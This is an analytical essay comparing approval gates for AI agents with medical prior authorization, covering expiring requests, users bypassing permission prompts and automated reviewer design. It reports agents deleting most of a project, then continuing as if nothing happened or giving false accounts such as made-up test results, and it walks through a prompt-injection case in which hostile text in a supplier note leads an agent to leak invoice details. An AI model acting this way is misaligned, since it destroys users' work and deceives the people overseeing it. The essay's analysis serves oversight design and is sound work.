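Sometimes an answer comes too late to be useful. Suppose the finance analyst's report is due at 5 p.m. and the operations team approves the agent's access to the cloud bills at 6. The approval is too late to help the analyst and gives the agent access it doesn't need. A request should therefore expire once the access is no longer needed, so that a reviewer who reaches it late can't approve it by mistake.

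The organization also has to decide what happens to a request that expires. In *SARC*, a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, Besanson (2026) argues that the system should refuse it. In one example, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds, and denies it if no manager has answered by then. Besanson objects that approving by default would let actions through without review whenever the reviewers are overloaded.

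Suppose requests expire after ten minutes in the engineer's queue, and her review times follow the exponential pattern that queueing models often use (v = 1). By my calculation, about 2% of requests would expire at 15 requests an hour, 11% at 27 and 35% at 45. If expired requests were approved by default, more than a third of all requests would go through without review at the busiest level. An agent following hostile instructions could exploit this by flooding the queue.

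Refusing by default doesn't make the review any better, though. Take the hypothetical reviewer with a score of 78. If 35% of good and bad requests alike expire, the score falls to about 51 under either default:

| | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No requests expire | 80% | 2% | 78 |
| 35% expire, system refuses them | 87% | 36% | 51 |
| 35% expire, system approves them | 52% | 1% | 51 |

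The default only determines which mistakes occur. Refusing is usually the better default for agents, since wrong approvals tend to do more harm than wrong refusals. But if an agent asks to stop a faulty program that is running up a huge bill, refusing by default lets the bill grow. For requests like this, the organization could agree beforehand on a smaller, easily reversed step, such as pausing the program.

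Prior authorization effectively refuses by default, because the insurer hasn't agreed to pay until it approves. If the insurer doesn't answer, the patient waiting for hip treatment is the one who suffers. This is a good reason to give the insurer a deadline. An operations team that refuses by default should probably have one too, because otherwise it could keep the system safe by never answering requests.

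Besanson bases the time limit on how soon the action becomes harder to undo. That makes most sense when the agent acts first and someone reviews the action afterwards. For instance, if the agent moves files to a trash folder that empties after 30 days, the system could restore them on day 29 unless someone has approved the deletion. An action still waiting for approval has nothing to undo, so its deadline should depend on when it stops being useful.

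It also matters whether the agent can tell a refusal from an expired request. In Besanson's design, the agent makes a new plan if a manager refuses, but its run ends if the request expires. Ending the run is drastic for a long task, but an agent that treated an expired request as a refusal might immediately send several alternatives and make the queue longer. Besanson tested the design only on a simulated purchasing task, so we don't know how well people would cope with it.

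### Do developers get more done without the wait?

Anthropic gives one figure for how approval prompts affect developers' output. It says that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted Claude Code's auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed sets of changes to a project's code). "Ship" suggests that the project accepted the changes, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted only accepted pull requests or all submitted ones.

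Removing the wait could well have this effect, particularly for long jobs. The vehicle company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight, when a single approval prompt could stop the work until morning. But the 25% figure is weak evidence of the effect, because developers or their employers chose whether to use auto mode. Those who chose it may already have used agents more, or had more routine work that suits agents, so they might have produced more pull requests even without auto mode. Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for such differences.

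More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work. Developers might split the same work into smaller pieces, or spend the following month fixing the agent's mistakes. A company could get a better answer by randomly assigning teams to the two modes for a few months, then comparing how much accepted work each group produced and how much of it later needed fixing.

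## Abandonment: dropping the action or dropping the gate

An approval gate changes behaviour before anyone reviews a request. A physician who knows that a drug needs authorization may prescribe a different one, and a company that bills for unnecessary services may stop offering them. Requests that are never submitted don't appear in approval rates, denial rates or appeals.

The reviewer would have been right to refuse some of those missing requests. Discouraging them is called deterrence, and it is a benefit of a gate. Other missing requests are for care that the patient needed. Losing one of these does the same harm as a wrong refusal, except that there is no decision to appeal. Both kinds show up in an insurer's records as a fall in the number of requests, so to tell them apart we have to know what happened to the people who gave up.

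### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Some Medicare patients regularly travel by ambulance to treatments such as dialysis. Medicare covers these rides only for patients who are bedbound or otherwise need an ambulance, but it still counted more than 10,000 a day in 2013. Federal inspectors had found that 20% of non-emergency ambulance trips lacked proper documentation.

In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. It added five states and Washington, DC, in January 2016. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* (Contreary, Asher and Coopersmith, 2022) compared patients there with similar patients in 13 other states from 2012 to 2019. The study covered 1.7 million people with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers, because more than 85% of riders had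 at least one of these conditions.

The share of patients who used the rides fell by 4.1 percentage points, or 61%, and spending on the rides fell by 77%. Total Medicare spending fell by $1,530 per patient per year, which is more than the $1,136 saved on the rides, so the costs don't seem to have moved elsewhere. Unplanned hospital admissions and emergency department visits fell slightly. The programme saved about $1 billion over five years and cost Medicare less than $40 million a year to run.

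Some of this effect probably came before any review. Use of the rides was already falling in these states in the year before the requirement began, possibly because ambulance companies expected it. Eliason, League and colleagues (2021), in *Ambulance Taxis*, found that the number of companies providing the rides also dropped sharply. Patients' health outcomes did not change, so they conclude that most of the rides had not been medically necessary. The University of Utah's *Regulate before or litigate after* puts their estimate of the fall in rides at 68%. Criminal cases against fraudulent companies reduced monthly rides by only 24%, and civil suits had no measurable effect.

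However, some patients may have lost rides they needed. Among people with kidney failure, the share who had emergency dialysis in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about 19%, and slightly fewer had scheduled dialysis. Most of these patients had never used the ambulances, so if all the extra emergency dialysis was among people who had lost their rides, it could have affected up to about a third of them.

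Hospitalizations for complications of kidney failure fell over the same period, so there is no sign that the emergencies led to worse outcomes. Contreary and colleagues suggest checking whether these patients lived far from a clinic or had no public transport and, if so, adjusting the requirement for them. They also expect smaller savings elsewhere, because Medicare had chosen some of the first states for their exceptionally heavy use of ambulances.

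### Treatment for opioid addiction

Buprenorphine-naloxone is a medication for opioid addiction. Its main ingredient, buprenorphine, substantially reduces the risk of death. Insurers have often required prior authorization for the medication, partly because of its cost and partly because some patients pass it on to others.

Medicare's private drug plans each decide which drugs need authorization, so researchers can compare plans that changed their rules with plans that didn't. Mark, Parish and Zarkin (2020) made this comparison for buprenorphine-naloxone from 2012 to 2017 in *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions*. In the 206 plans that dropped the requirement, new prescriptions rose by about 28% and total prescriptions more than doubled, relative to plans that kept it. In the 485 plans that added it, new prescriptions fell by about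 15% and total prescriptions by about 60%, relative to plans that never had it.

The researchers also estimate that dropping the requirement reduced hospital admissions by 24% and emergency department visits by 36%. By their figures, drug spending rose by $49 and other medical spending fell by $479, so the requirement cost far more than it saved. A plan that covers only drugs might still want to keep it, because someone else pays for hospital care.

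These health estimates are much weaker evidence than the prescription counts. Mark and colleagues estimated how the requirement affected prescriptions, then how prescriptions related to admissions across all the plans, and multiplied the two results. They did not directly compare admissions before and after a plan changed its rules. If patients in plans with more prescriptions also had better doctors, the drug's estimated effect would include the effect of those doctors.

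The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. It implies about one fewer admission for every three extra prescriptions, although only 28% of these patients were admitted to hospital at all in 2012. Other research has found that patients on buprenorphine use hospitals less, so a reduction is plausible, but the true effect is probably much smaller.

Later studies of Medicaid suggest that removing prior authorization doesn't always increase treatment. *Removal of Medicaid Prior Authorization Requirements and Buprenorphine Treatment* (Christine, Larochelle and colleagues, 2023) compared six states that removed the requirement with 17 that kept it. The estimated change in prescriptions was −1.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −31% to +41%, so a large effect in either direction is possible. Prescriptions rose by about 40% in states where few patients had been getting buprenorphine.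 *Buprenorphine Use Trends Following Removal of Prior Authorization Policies* (Keshwani, Maguire and colleagues, 2022) found an increase in Illinois but not in California.

One possible explanation is that the requirement was only one of several obstacles. Clinicians also needed a special federal waiver to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction during this period, and fewer than 4% of those eligible prescribed it, so removing the requirement would not have helped patients who couldn't find a prescriber.

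### Half switched drugs and half took nothing

The strongest evidence on abandonment comes from *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024), which studied low-income Medicare patients. When such a patient's drug plan closes or becomes too expensive for the full subsidy to cover, the government often assigns the patient to another plan at random. The study used these assignments to compare people in the same region and year whose plans had different rules for the same drug. In New York in 2009, for example, six of the nine available plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required authorization. Patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs under any of the plans, so price can't explain the differences between the groups.

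Requiring authorization for a drug reduced the number of people who took it by 26.9%. About half of those who gave it up took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The requirements saved about $96 per patient per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, because the substitutes were much cheaper. The researchers put the cost of the paperwork at about $10 per patient per year, based on earlier estimates of what each request costs clinicians and insurers.

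Refusals explain very little of this reduction. Of every 100 patients who would have taken a drug without the requirement, about 73 still took it. Brot and colleagues assume that insurers refuse 4% of requests, so 73 approvals imply about 76 requests and 3 refusals. Nobody made a request for the other 24 patients. Even if insurers refused 15%, the highest rate the researchers consider, nobody would have made a request for about 14 of the 27 patients who did not take the drug. An insurer that approves nearly every request can therefore still prevent a lot of treatment, and its published figures will not show this, just as they do not show the errors in denials that nobody appeals.

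The researchers think many of the patients who took nothing learned about the requirement at the pharmacy and never went back to their doctor. They cite an industry survey in which 83% of authorization requests began only after the patient encountered the requirement, and 17% began when the doctor wrote the prescription. A warning on the doctor's screen might therefore prevent some of these cases without changing the insurer's criteria.

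It is much less clear whether the savings were worth it. The study's results on patients' health were too imprecise to show harm or benefit, so the researchers estimated what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without. Those drugs were worth about $56 per patient per year if the requirement deterred only the patients who valued a drug least, and about $207 if it deterred patients at random. The savings after paperwork were $86, so the requirement looks worthwhile in the first case and harmful in the second.

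The savings also depend on which drugs need authorization. Insurers mostly chose expensive drugs that few people take, so there were relatively few forms to fill in. When the researchers simulated extending the requirement to every unrestricted drug, the extra paperwork cost more than the requirement saved. About 91% of the patients who gave up one of these drugs would have taken nothing instead.

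### Does hassle put off the right people?

In theory, hassle could discourage doubtful requests, leaving fewer for the reviewer to screen out. Two studies tested this by separating people who gave up from people whose requests the insurer refused.

*Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) studied drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme. Some plans there required authorization only for children on one side of an age limit, so the researchers could compare patients just above and just below it. The requirement reduced use of the drugs by 14.7%. The researchers also used the plans' approval criteria to identify patients who qualified. Insurers should approve these patients' requests, so any fall in their use of the drugs must come from the hassle of requesting authorization. The insurers' screening also reduced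 use, but by less than the hassle did.

Gandhi and Shi (2025), in *Screening Through Soft Spending Limits*, reached a similar conclusion about physical therapy. In 2006, Medicare set a yearly limit of $1,740 per patient, which therapists could exceed if they documented medical need. Denials produced 58% of the savings, and patients who stopped before the limit produced the other 42%. The denials fell mainly on patients with less need for therapy, but the patients who stopped on their own seemed to need it about as much as those who continued.

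The limit did not measurably worsen patients' health overall, but patients of small practices were 55% more likely to be denied therapy than patients of large practices with the same need. Gandhi and Shi attribute this largely to large practices learning the paperwork sooner, because they handled more cases near the limit.

Hassle therefore seems a poor substitute for review, because it deters good requests about as readily as bad ones. It may discriminate a little, since Brot and colleagues found somewhat smaller reductions for types of drugs with especially large health benefits. But if hassle is roughly indiscriminate, a gate's effect depends heavily on how much misuse there was to begin with. If a gate deters 60 of every 100 requesters regardless of need, and 80 of the 100 requests are improper, it prevents 48 improper requests and loses 12 good ones. If only 10 are improper, it prevents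 6 and loses 54.

This is probably a large part of why the ambulance programme worked. Medicare had picked a service with a long record of misuse, in some of the states that used it most. The case for restricting buprenorphine-naloxone was weaker, and Mark and colleagues conclude that insurers' worries about its cost and misuse may be unfounded.

What people do after they give up also matters. A dialysis patient who loses ambulance rides but can sit in a car may still get to the clinic. Other patients may have had no other way to get there, which would fit the extra emergency dialysis. A person with an opioid addiction who leaves the pharmacy with nothing may go back to using opioids. Before adding a gate, it makes sense to ask what the requester's next best option is and whether they can use it.

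### Users who switch the prompts off

A patient who gives up on prior authorization goes without the treatment, but an agent's user can often turn the gate off. Abandonment with agents therefore usually means that the action goes ahead without review.

Dropping the gate is common, according to figures Anthropic published on Claude Code in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash shell command.

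The 62% probably overstates how many users have given up on review. It includes anyone who once told the agent to stop asking about a harmless command, which can be a sensible decision. The 25% is more worrying because those sessions began with no approval prompts, though some of them may have run on disposable machines where little could go wrong.

Users can also make the prompts nearly useless without turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some Bash commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a program such as Python. Because a Python script can delete files or send data, a rule allowing Python in practice allows almost anything.

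The 5% and 43% may be shares of all these users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of all users with a very broad rule could be anywhere from about 24% to 48%. The share with any rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic later made its automated reviewer the default, partly in response to these figures. In that mode, Claude Code ignores the very broad rules, but they apply again if the user switches to another mode. The software company Gusto adopted the automated reviewer because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

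Independent researchers have found the same behaviour in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 13 agent products, and in 80 of its 290 reports a contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could clear out some duplicate files. This left everything else unprotected too, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

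Sandboxes can fail in a similar way. The researchers describe sandboxes that blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. Some products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users may disable the sandbox entirely.

But we can't use these reports to work out how much more dangerous it is to run an agent without prompts. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts disabled. Those similar shares would suggest that disabling prompts makes almost no difference, but the comparison is very rough. The full set of reports covers other products and an earlier period, and 83 of them describe weaknesses that had not yet caused any known harm. The reports also come from public places such as bug trackers and social media, where users who disable prompts may be less inclined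 to complain when something goes wrong.

The pattern is different when an operations team controls the gate. An analyst who needs access to the company's cloud bills can't switch off the approval queue. If requests take two days, the analyst may give up on the report, as some patients give up on a drug. The analyst may instead borrow a colleague's access, which avoids review and leaves no trace in the queue. The company would need to watch for both, since either one makes the queue shorter.

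### A strict gate or one that people keep

A strict gate that many people disable can protect less than a lighter one that they leave on. Whether it does depends on three things, which multiply together:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share of users who keep the gate × share of dangerous actions it asks about × catch rate on those it asks about

Suppose a company has 1,000 users, and each user's agent will attempt one dangerous command. If the company uses a strict gate that requires approval for every command, 400 users turn it off. If it uses a lighter gate that requires approval for far fewer commands, including 70% of the dangerous ones, 50 users turn it off.

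| | Strict gate | Lighter gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who keep the gate on | 600 | 950 |
| Dangerous commands that users are asked about | 600 | 665 |
| Dangerous commands stopped if users refuse 15% of them | 90 | 100 |
| Dangerous commands stopped if users refuse 30% of them | 180 | 200 |

The lighter gate does slightly better even if users are equally attentive under both. Users who see fewer prompts may well read them more carefully, which would widen the gap. If they refuse 30% of the dangerous commands under the lighter gate and 15% under the strict one, the lighter gate stops 200 and the strict gate stops 90.

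The strict gate can also stop more dangerous commands than the lighter one. If only 250 users turned it off, in line with the share of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, it would stop about 113 dangerous commands at a 15% catch rate, while the lighter gate would stop 100. So a high number of users disabling a gate isn't enough to show that it is too strict. We also need to know how many dangerous actions the lighter gate would not cover, and whether people would pay more attention to the remaining prompts.

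Choosing which commands to leave out is hard, partly because rules that match a command's text are easy to get around. YoloFS, a file system built by the researchers who collected the damage reports, looks at what a command does to the files instead. It sets the agent's changes aside until the user accepts them at the end, and interrupts only for certain kinds of access, such as reading a private key. In tests on 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. These results are promising, but they don't show whether people would leave the system on during months of real work.

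The example also assumes that every user's agent is equally likely to do something dangerous. If users who disable the prompts give their agents longer and riskier jobs, losing their review matters more than the table suggests. It matters less if they were approving everything anyway.

For the same reason, forbidding users to turn off a strict gate may achieve little. Suppose the 400 users in the example had to keep it on and, out of annoyance, refused only 2% of dangerous commands. The gate would then stop 98 dangerous commands instead of 90, but they would have to answer every prompt.

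## How the wording of a request shapes the decision

A requester who neither gives up nor bypasses review can still change the outcome by rewording the request. The insurer's nurse never meets the patient with the broken hip, so the decision depends on what the hospital writes about her.

Suppose the approval criteria include how much help a patient needs to walk. The hospital can supply that fact from the therapist's notes. It can present true facts in a way that favours approval, for example by dwelling on her bad days. It can also exaggerate by describing her as weaker than she is, or misstate the facts by reporting a problem she doesn't have.

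Supplying a missing fact helps the nurse tell which patients need the stay. Presenting a case favourably probably helps weak requests about as much as strong ones. Exaggerating or misstating facts does more damage, because the nurse can no longer rely on the file and approval starts to depend on which hospitals are willing to be dishonest. The boundaries between these practices aren't sharp, since describing how ill someone is often takes judgement.

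### Why some physicians bend the facts

*Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia et al., 2000) reports a 1998 mail survey of 1,124 practising American physicians, of whom 720 replied. The survey asked how often in the past year they had done any of three things to get coverage for care a patient needed: exaggerated the severity of a condition, changed the billing diagnosis, or reported signs or symptoms the patient didn't have. Of those who replied, 39% had done at least one of these "sometimes" or more often. According to Relias Media's *Study*, exaggerating severity was the most common at 28%, while 10% had reported symptoms the patient didn't have.

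The 39% is a share of physicians, so it doesn't measure what share of requests were untrue. The survey questions also covered insurers' payment rules in general, not just prior authorization. Some physicians may have been reluctant to admit misreporting, so the true figure could be higher. The survey is also nearly thirty years old.

Many of these physicians seem to have thought they were doing the right thing. Wynia and colleagues call the practice "covert advocacy". According to California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS*, 29% of respondents said that gaming the system was necessary to provide high-quality care. Physicians who believed this had 3.67 times the odds of using one of the tactics, which is roughly consistent with about 61% of the believers using one and 30% of everyone else. The belief may not have caused the behaviour, because people who already bend the rules have a reason to decide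 that doing so is justified. Greater worry about prosecution for fraud made no measurable difference to whether physicians used the tactics.

Geist (2003), in *When and Why Physicians Deceive*, interviewed 24 physicians in Connecticut and heard three main defences of deception: that it helped the patient, that it preserved the physician's freedom to make medical decisions, and that the system was so irrational that its rules didn't deserve respect. Physicians often described the deception in softer terms, such as stretching the truth. Some deceptions also raised the physician's own income, which the first defence doesn't cover. One gastroenterologist rejected the practice altogether as a "slippery slope".

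Physicians seem to distinguish between patients when deciding whether to deceive an insurer. In *Lying for patients*, Freeman, Rathore and colleagues (1999) asked physicians about six hypothetical cases. As many as 58% were willing to deceive an insurer to get a patient a needed heart bypass, but only 2.5% would do so for cosmetic nose surgery, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Doctors in Study Back Lying to Aid HMO Patients*. The sample was small, at 169 internists (California Healthline, *INSURANCE FRAUD*), and physicians might not do in practice what they said they would do in a hypothetical case.

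If physicians judge patients' needs well, their misreporting may undo some of the insurer's wrongful refusals. I find this defence stronger for the individual patient than for the system. Geist points out that only patients with a willing physician benefit, and that quiet deception leaves a bad rule unchallenged. The deception also makes the rule look better than it is, because the insurer records a high approval rate and patients who appear to meet the criteria.

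Medical records offer a check that doesn't depend on people admitting what they did. Leumit Health Services, an Israeli health plan, required approval for a newer, more expensive type of blood pressure drug. Patients could qualify if they had side effects from an older type. The plan dropped the requirement in stages, ending in 2011, as cheap generic versions arrived.

Kahan, Waitman and Chinitz (2016), in *Revealed Opportunism*, found that recorded side effects fell as the requirement went away. Among patients new to the older drugs, the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2012. Among patients who had taken them for at least a year, it fell from 5.4 in 2008 to 1.9. The second fall is more suspicious because the main side effect, a cough, rarely first appears after a year of treatment.

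But physicians may also have stopped recording real coughs once a record no longer helped the patient. Even the highest recorded rate, 1%, was at the bottom of the range that clinical studies report (1% to 39%). Among new patients, the decline began before the plan lifted any part of the requirement. So the requirement probably changed what physicians wrote, but we can't tell from the figures whether they invented coughs or recorded real ones only because the insurer asked.

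### What a practised clinic can get approved

Skill in making requests matters even if nobody misstates anything. In 2021, the University of Florida's proton therapy centre, which treats cancer with an expensive form of radiation, reorganized how it requests authorization. Commercial insurers had been approving 63% of its proton therapy requests, and they approved 93.6% in the six months after the centre phased in the changes, according to *Strategic Operational Redesign Improves Prior Authorization Access* (Brooks, Giap and colleagues, 2023).

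The centre added four people to a team of seven. Two were specialists in planning radiation doses, who helped write appeals and prepare treatment plans for comparison. The other two were authorization experts. Consultants trained the team weekly on insurers' policies and on writing effective letters. The team also held insurers to their legal deadlines and took some refusals directly to outside review.

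Refusals fell from 37% of requests to 6.4%. If the patients were similar in both periods, about five in six of those refused under the old process would have been approved under the new one. Insurers must then have wrongly refused many patients before the change or wrongly approved many after it. Either way, their decisions depended heavily on something other than the patient's condition.

The patients treated before and after the change may have differed, though, since the number of commercially insured patients starting proton therapy each month rose from 16 to 25. The centre also changed its letters, staffing and enforcement of deadlines at the same time, so it's impossible to say how much the wording contributed. Brooks helped design the programme, and the study had no comparison group. Even after the change, outside reviewers approved only 21% of the disputed cases that reached them,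 which suggests that insurers had a defensible position in many of those cases.

A clinic that can't afford to hire eleven people for this work may get worse results for patients who need treatment just as much. This happened to small physical therapy practices in Gandhi and Shi's study. Rural hospitals worry about the same problem with today's denials, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

An insurer can reduce the advantage of clinics that write good letters by asking every clinic the same specific questions. These questions help inexperienced clinics supply the right facts, but they leave less room to explain an unusual patient. An operations team that approves agents' requests faces a similar choice. If its tickets have a single blank box for the reason, analysts who know what engineers want to hear will probably get approvals more easily than others.

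### AI on both sides

Software that drafts requests could help smaller clinics catch up, since buying it is probably easier than hiring four specialists. Clinicians increasingly use AI to prepare requests and appeal denials, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Patients have begun using it too. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* describes tools from the startup Sheer Health and the nonprofit Counterforce Health that analyse a denial letter, compare it with the patient's policy and draft an appeal. By November 2026, Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, was encouraging TIME's readers to use AI for their own appeals.

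Insurers also use AI. In a survey by state insurance regulators, 84% of 93 large insurers used it for some purpose. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that this figure covers a broad range of tasks, including disease management, so it isn't the share of insurers that use AI to decide requests. UnitedHealth and Cigna told Healthcare Brew that they don't use AI to deny care, but providers say insurers do.

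TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* reports that the Peterson Health Technology Institute brought together leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and government, and concluded that AI was worsening the basic problems of prior authorization and raising medical spending. This early conclusion is the informed opinion of people who see the systems at work, but it doesn't measure whether decisions have become more or less accurate.

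Easier appeals could greatly increase the number of cases to review. Patients and clinicians appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, roughly one in nine. If AI raised that share to half, there would be about two million appeals. This would help some patients who needed the care and would otherwise have given up, but insurers would need far more reviewers or more automation.

With AI drafting, a long, careful letter would also become weaker evidence that a physician thought the case was worth the effort. If the draft includes a symptom that isn't in the patient's record, a busy physician may sign it without noticing. The insurer then receives a false statement even though nobody meant to deceive it.

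### A confident summary or an obscure command

Agents' requests have the same problem. An agent that asks to "remove old branches that are no longer needed" may leave out that the branches are on the team's server and that it never checked whether anyone needs them. The request sounds complete because it doesn't mention what the agent hasn't checked.

Agents often don't notice the damage they have done. In 68% of the damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. Immediately after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. People chose which cases to report, so these figures don't show how often agents' accounts are wrong in ordinary use. But an agent that can't recognize damage after a command has run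 is unlikely to warn the user beforehand.

An agent's summary of a command is easy to read but may be wrong. Showing the exact command avoids that risk, but the user may not be able to tell what it will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" gives only the script's name, not its contents. If a command builds a program from other people's packages, a malicious package might read the user's private keys, and nothing in the prompt would show this.

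### Hiding the agent's explanation

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from Claude Code's automated reviewer. It also hides the output of the agent's tools, such as the contents of files and web pages, because that output may contain hostile instructions.

Anthropic chose to show the reviewer the agent's commands and the user's messages after comparing this design with two alternatives. A reviewer that also saw the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. A reviewer that saw only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

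This is useful evidence that more information can make a reviewer worse. However, Anthropic doesn't give the error rates for the alternatives, and with only 52 cases, a modest difference could be due to chance. Anthropic suspects both that the agent's explanations were persuasive and that the reviewer had too much to read, but it describes adding the messages and the tool results together, so the result doesn't separate the two causes.

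The reviewer loses some useful context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a specific job number, the reviewer can't see whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection from hostile instructions.

A reviewer that can't see the agent's words can still misread the user's. The chosen design missed 17% of the 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

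### Showing what an action will do

A separate program can also work out an action's consequences and show them to the reviewer. This matters most when no single step looks wrong. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

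The paper's experiment compared four approval screens. Each of 80 volunteers used one screen to decide on 12 requests, half of which were harmful. The first, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the consequence screen, had the same facts as the log, but it quoted the user's restriction, put the combined effect in one statement above the buttons and linked that statement to the supporting events. It didn't tell the volunteer whether the action broke the rules.

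| Screen | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Score | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 45% | 8% | 37 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 47 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 55 | 39 seconds |
| Consequences | 76% | 14% | 62 | 33 seconds |

About three quarters of the improvement in the catch rate came from giving people the exact details, the instructions and the log, without a summary of the consequences. The extra benefit of the summary is less certain. After adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the summary than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The summary also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, since people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

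Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so the volunteers were probably more alert than reviewers who rarely see a harmful one. The fuller screen also takes longer to review. At 33 seconds per request, the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration would take about 6.6 hours, compared with 3.3 hours using the plain prompt. It therefore makes most sense to use the fuller screen for a small number of consequential requests.

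The agent doesn't write the summary, but reviewers still have to trust it. In a separate test, the program that tracks consequences detected 107 of 120 violations, and it did worse when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete. A reviewer who relies on a confidently worded summary might miss something they would have noticed in the log. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, and nobody has yet tested how people respond to wrong ones on this screen.

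A good prompt should also show whether the user can undo the action. YoloFS, the file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, goes further by making many changes reversible. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, without having to work this out from the commands. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

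That experiment tested agents, not how carefully people read the final list. The approach also can't undo an agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS still interrupts for private keys. It also wouldn't protect branches on the team's server, which is outside the local file system. The prompt for deleting those branches would need to show that they are on the server, list all fourteen, and warn if any contain work that exists nowhere else.

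### When the reason is in the account

Reviewers should consider the requester's explanation as well as the action, because the explanation can change the right decision. Suppose an agent asks an operations team to stop tonight's database backup. This looks like a bad idea until the agent explains that the database is corrupted and the backup will overwrite the last good copy. An engineer who sees only the action will probably refuse, and the company will lose its data.

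The engineer shouldn't just believe the explanation, though. Suppose 50 of 100 such requests are justified, and the agent gives a convincing reason for all 50 of them and for 45 of the others. A convincing reason then raises the chance that a request is justified from 50% to only about 53%. Suppose also that the database's error log supports the agent's claim in all 50 justified cases and in 2 of the others. If the engineer checks the log and it supports the claim, the chance is about 96%.

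So the explanation is useful mainly because it shows the engineer what to check. The same is true of prior authorization. The order for the hip patient's nursing facility stay doesn't show why she needs it, so the hospital has to tell the insurer that she can't yet climb the stairs to her home. The insurer can then look for a therapist's assessment that supports this. Some claims are much harder to check, and Kahan and colleagues warn that gaming is more likely when no laboratory test or scan can confirm a symptom.

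Sometimes the fact needed to make a decision is in neither the action nor the agent's account of it. Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on things only the user knows and hasn't said, which even a perfect model couldn't work out. In the branch deletion example, the agent could ask whether the user meant the branches on the server. The user can answer that more easily than a request to approve a command, and without having to trust the agent's explanation.

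Anthropic's decision to hide explanations still makes sense for an automated reviewer that can't investigate them and may be easy to persuade. But if that reviewer blocks the request to stop the backup, someone who can open the error log needs to see the agent's reason before the backup runs.

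## Exempting trusted requesters and routine actions

Even a well-written request takes time to review, and most requests turn out to be fine. Insurers and the makers of AI agents therefore let some actions go ahead without approval. They can exempt a requester with a good record, such as a surgeon whose requests insurers nearly always approve. They can also exempt a type of action for everyone, such as a heart ultrasound or a command that only lists files.

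Exempting a requester assumes that they will keep behaving as they have. A type of action can be exempted on a different assumption, that it will rarely do much harm even if someone takes it carelessly.

### Gold cards in Texas

A gold card exempts a clinician from prior authorization because insurers have nearly always approved their past requests. A 2021 Texas law requires insurers to offer gold cards. A clinician qualified if the insurer had approved at least 90% of their requests for a particular service over six months (Bowden, 2023, *Texas’ “Goldcarding” law*). State rules let insurers leave out anyone with fewer than five requests. The law covers state-regulated health plans and plans for state employees and teachers, but not Medicaid.

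While a clinician has the exemption, the insurer can't refuse payment on the grounds that the care was unnecessary, unless the clinician misrepresented the case or didn't provide the care. To withdraw the exemption, the insurer has to review a random sample of 5 to 20 past claims and find that fewer than 90% met its criteria. The clinician can then ask for an independent review.

Very few providers qualified for an exemption. In a January 2023 state survey, only 4% of providers on average had made enough requests for an insurer to evaluate them. Insurers exempted 74% of those they evaluated, or 3% of all providers. The minimum number of requests therefore excluded 96% of providers, while the 90% threshold excluded only about 1%. Some of the 96% probably needed authorization too rarely for an exemption to matter to them.

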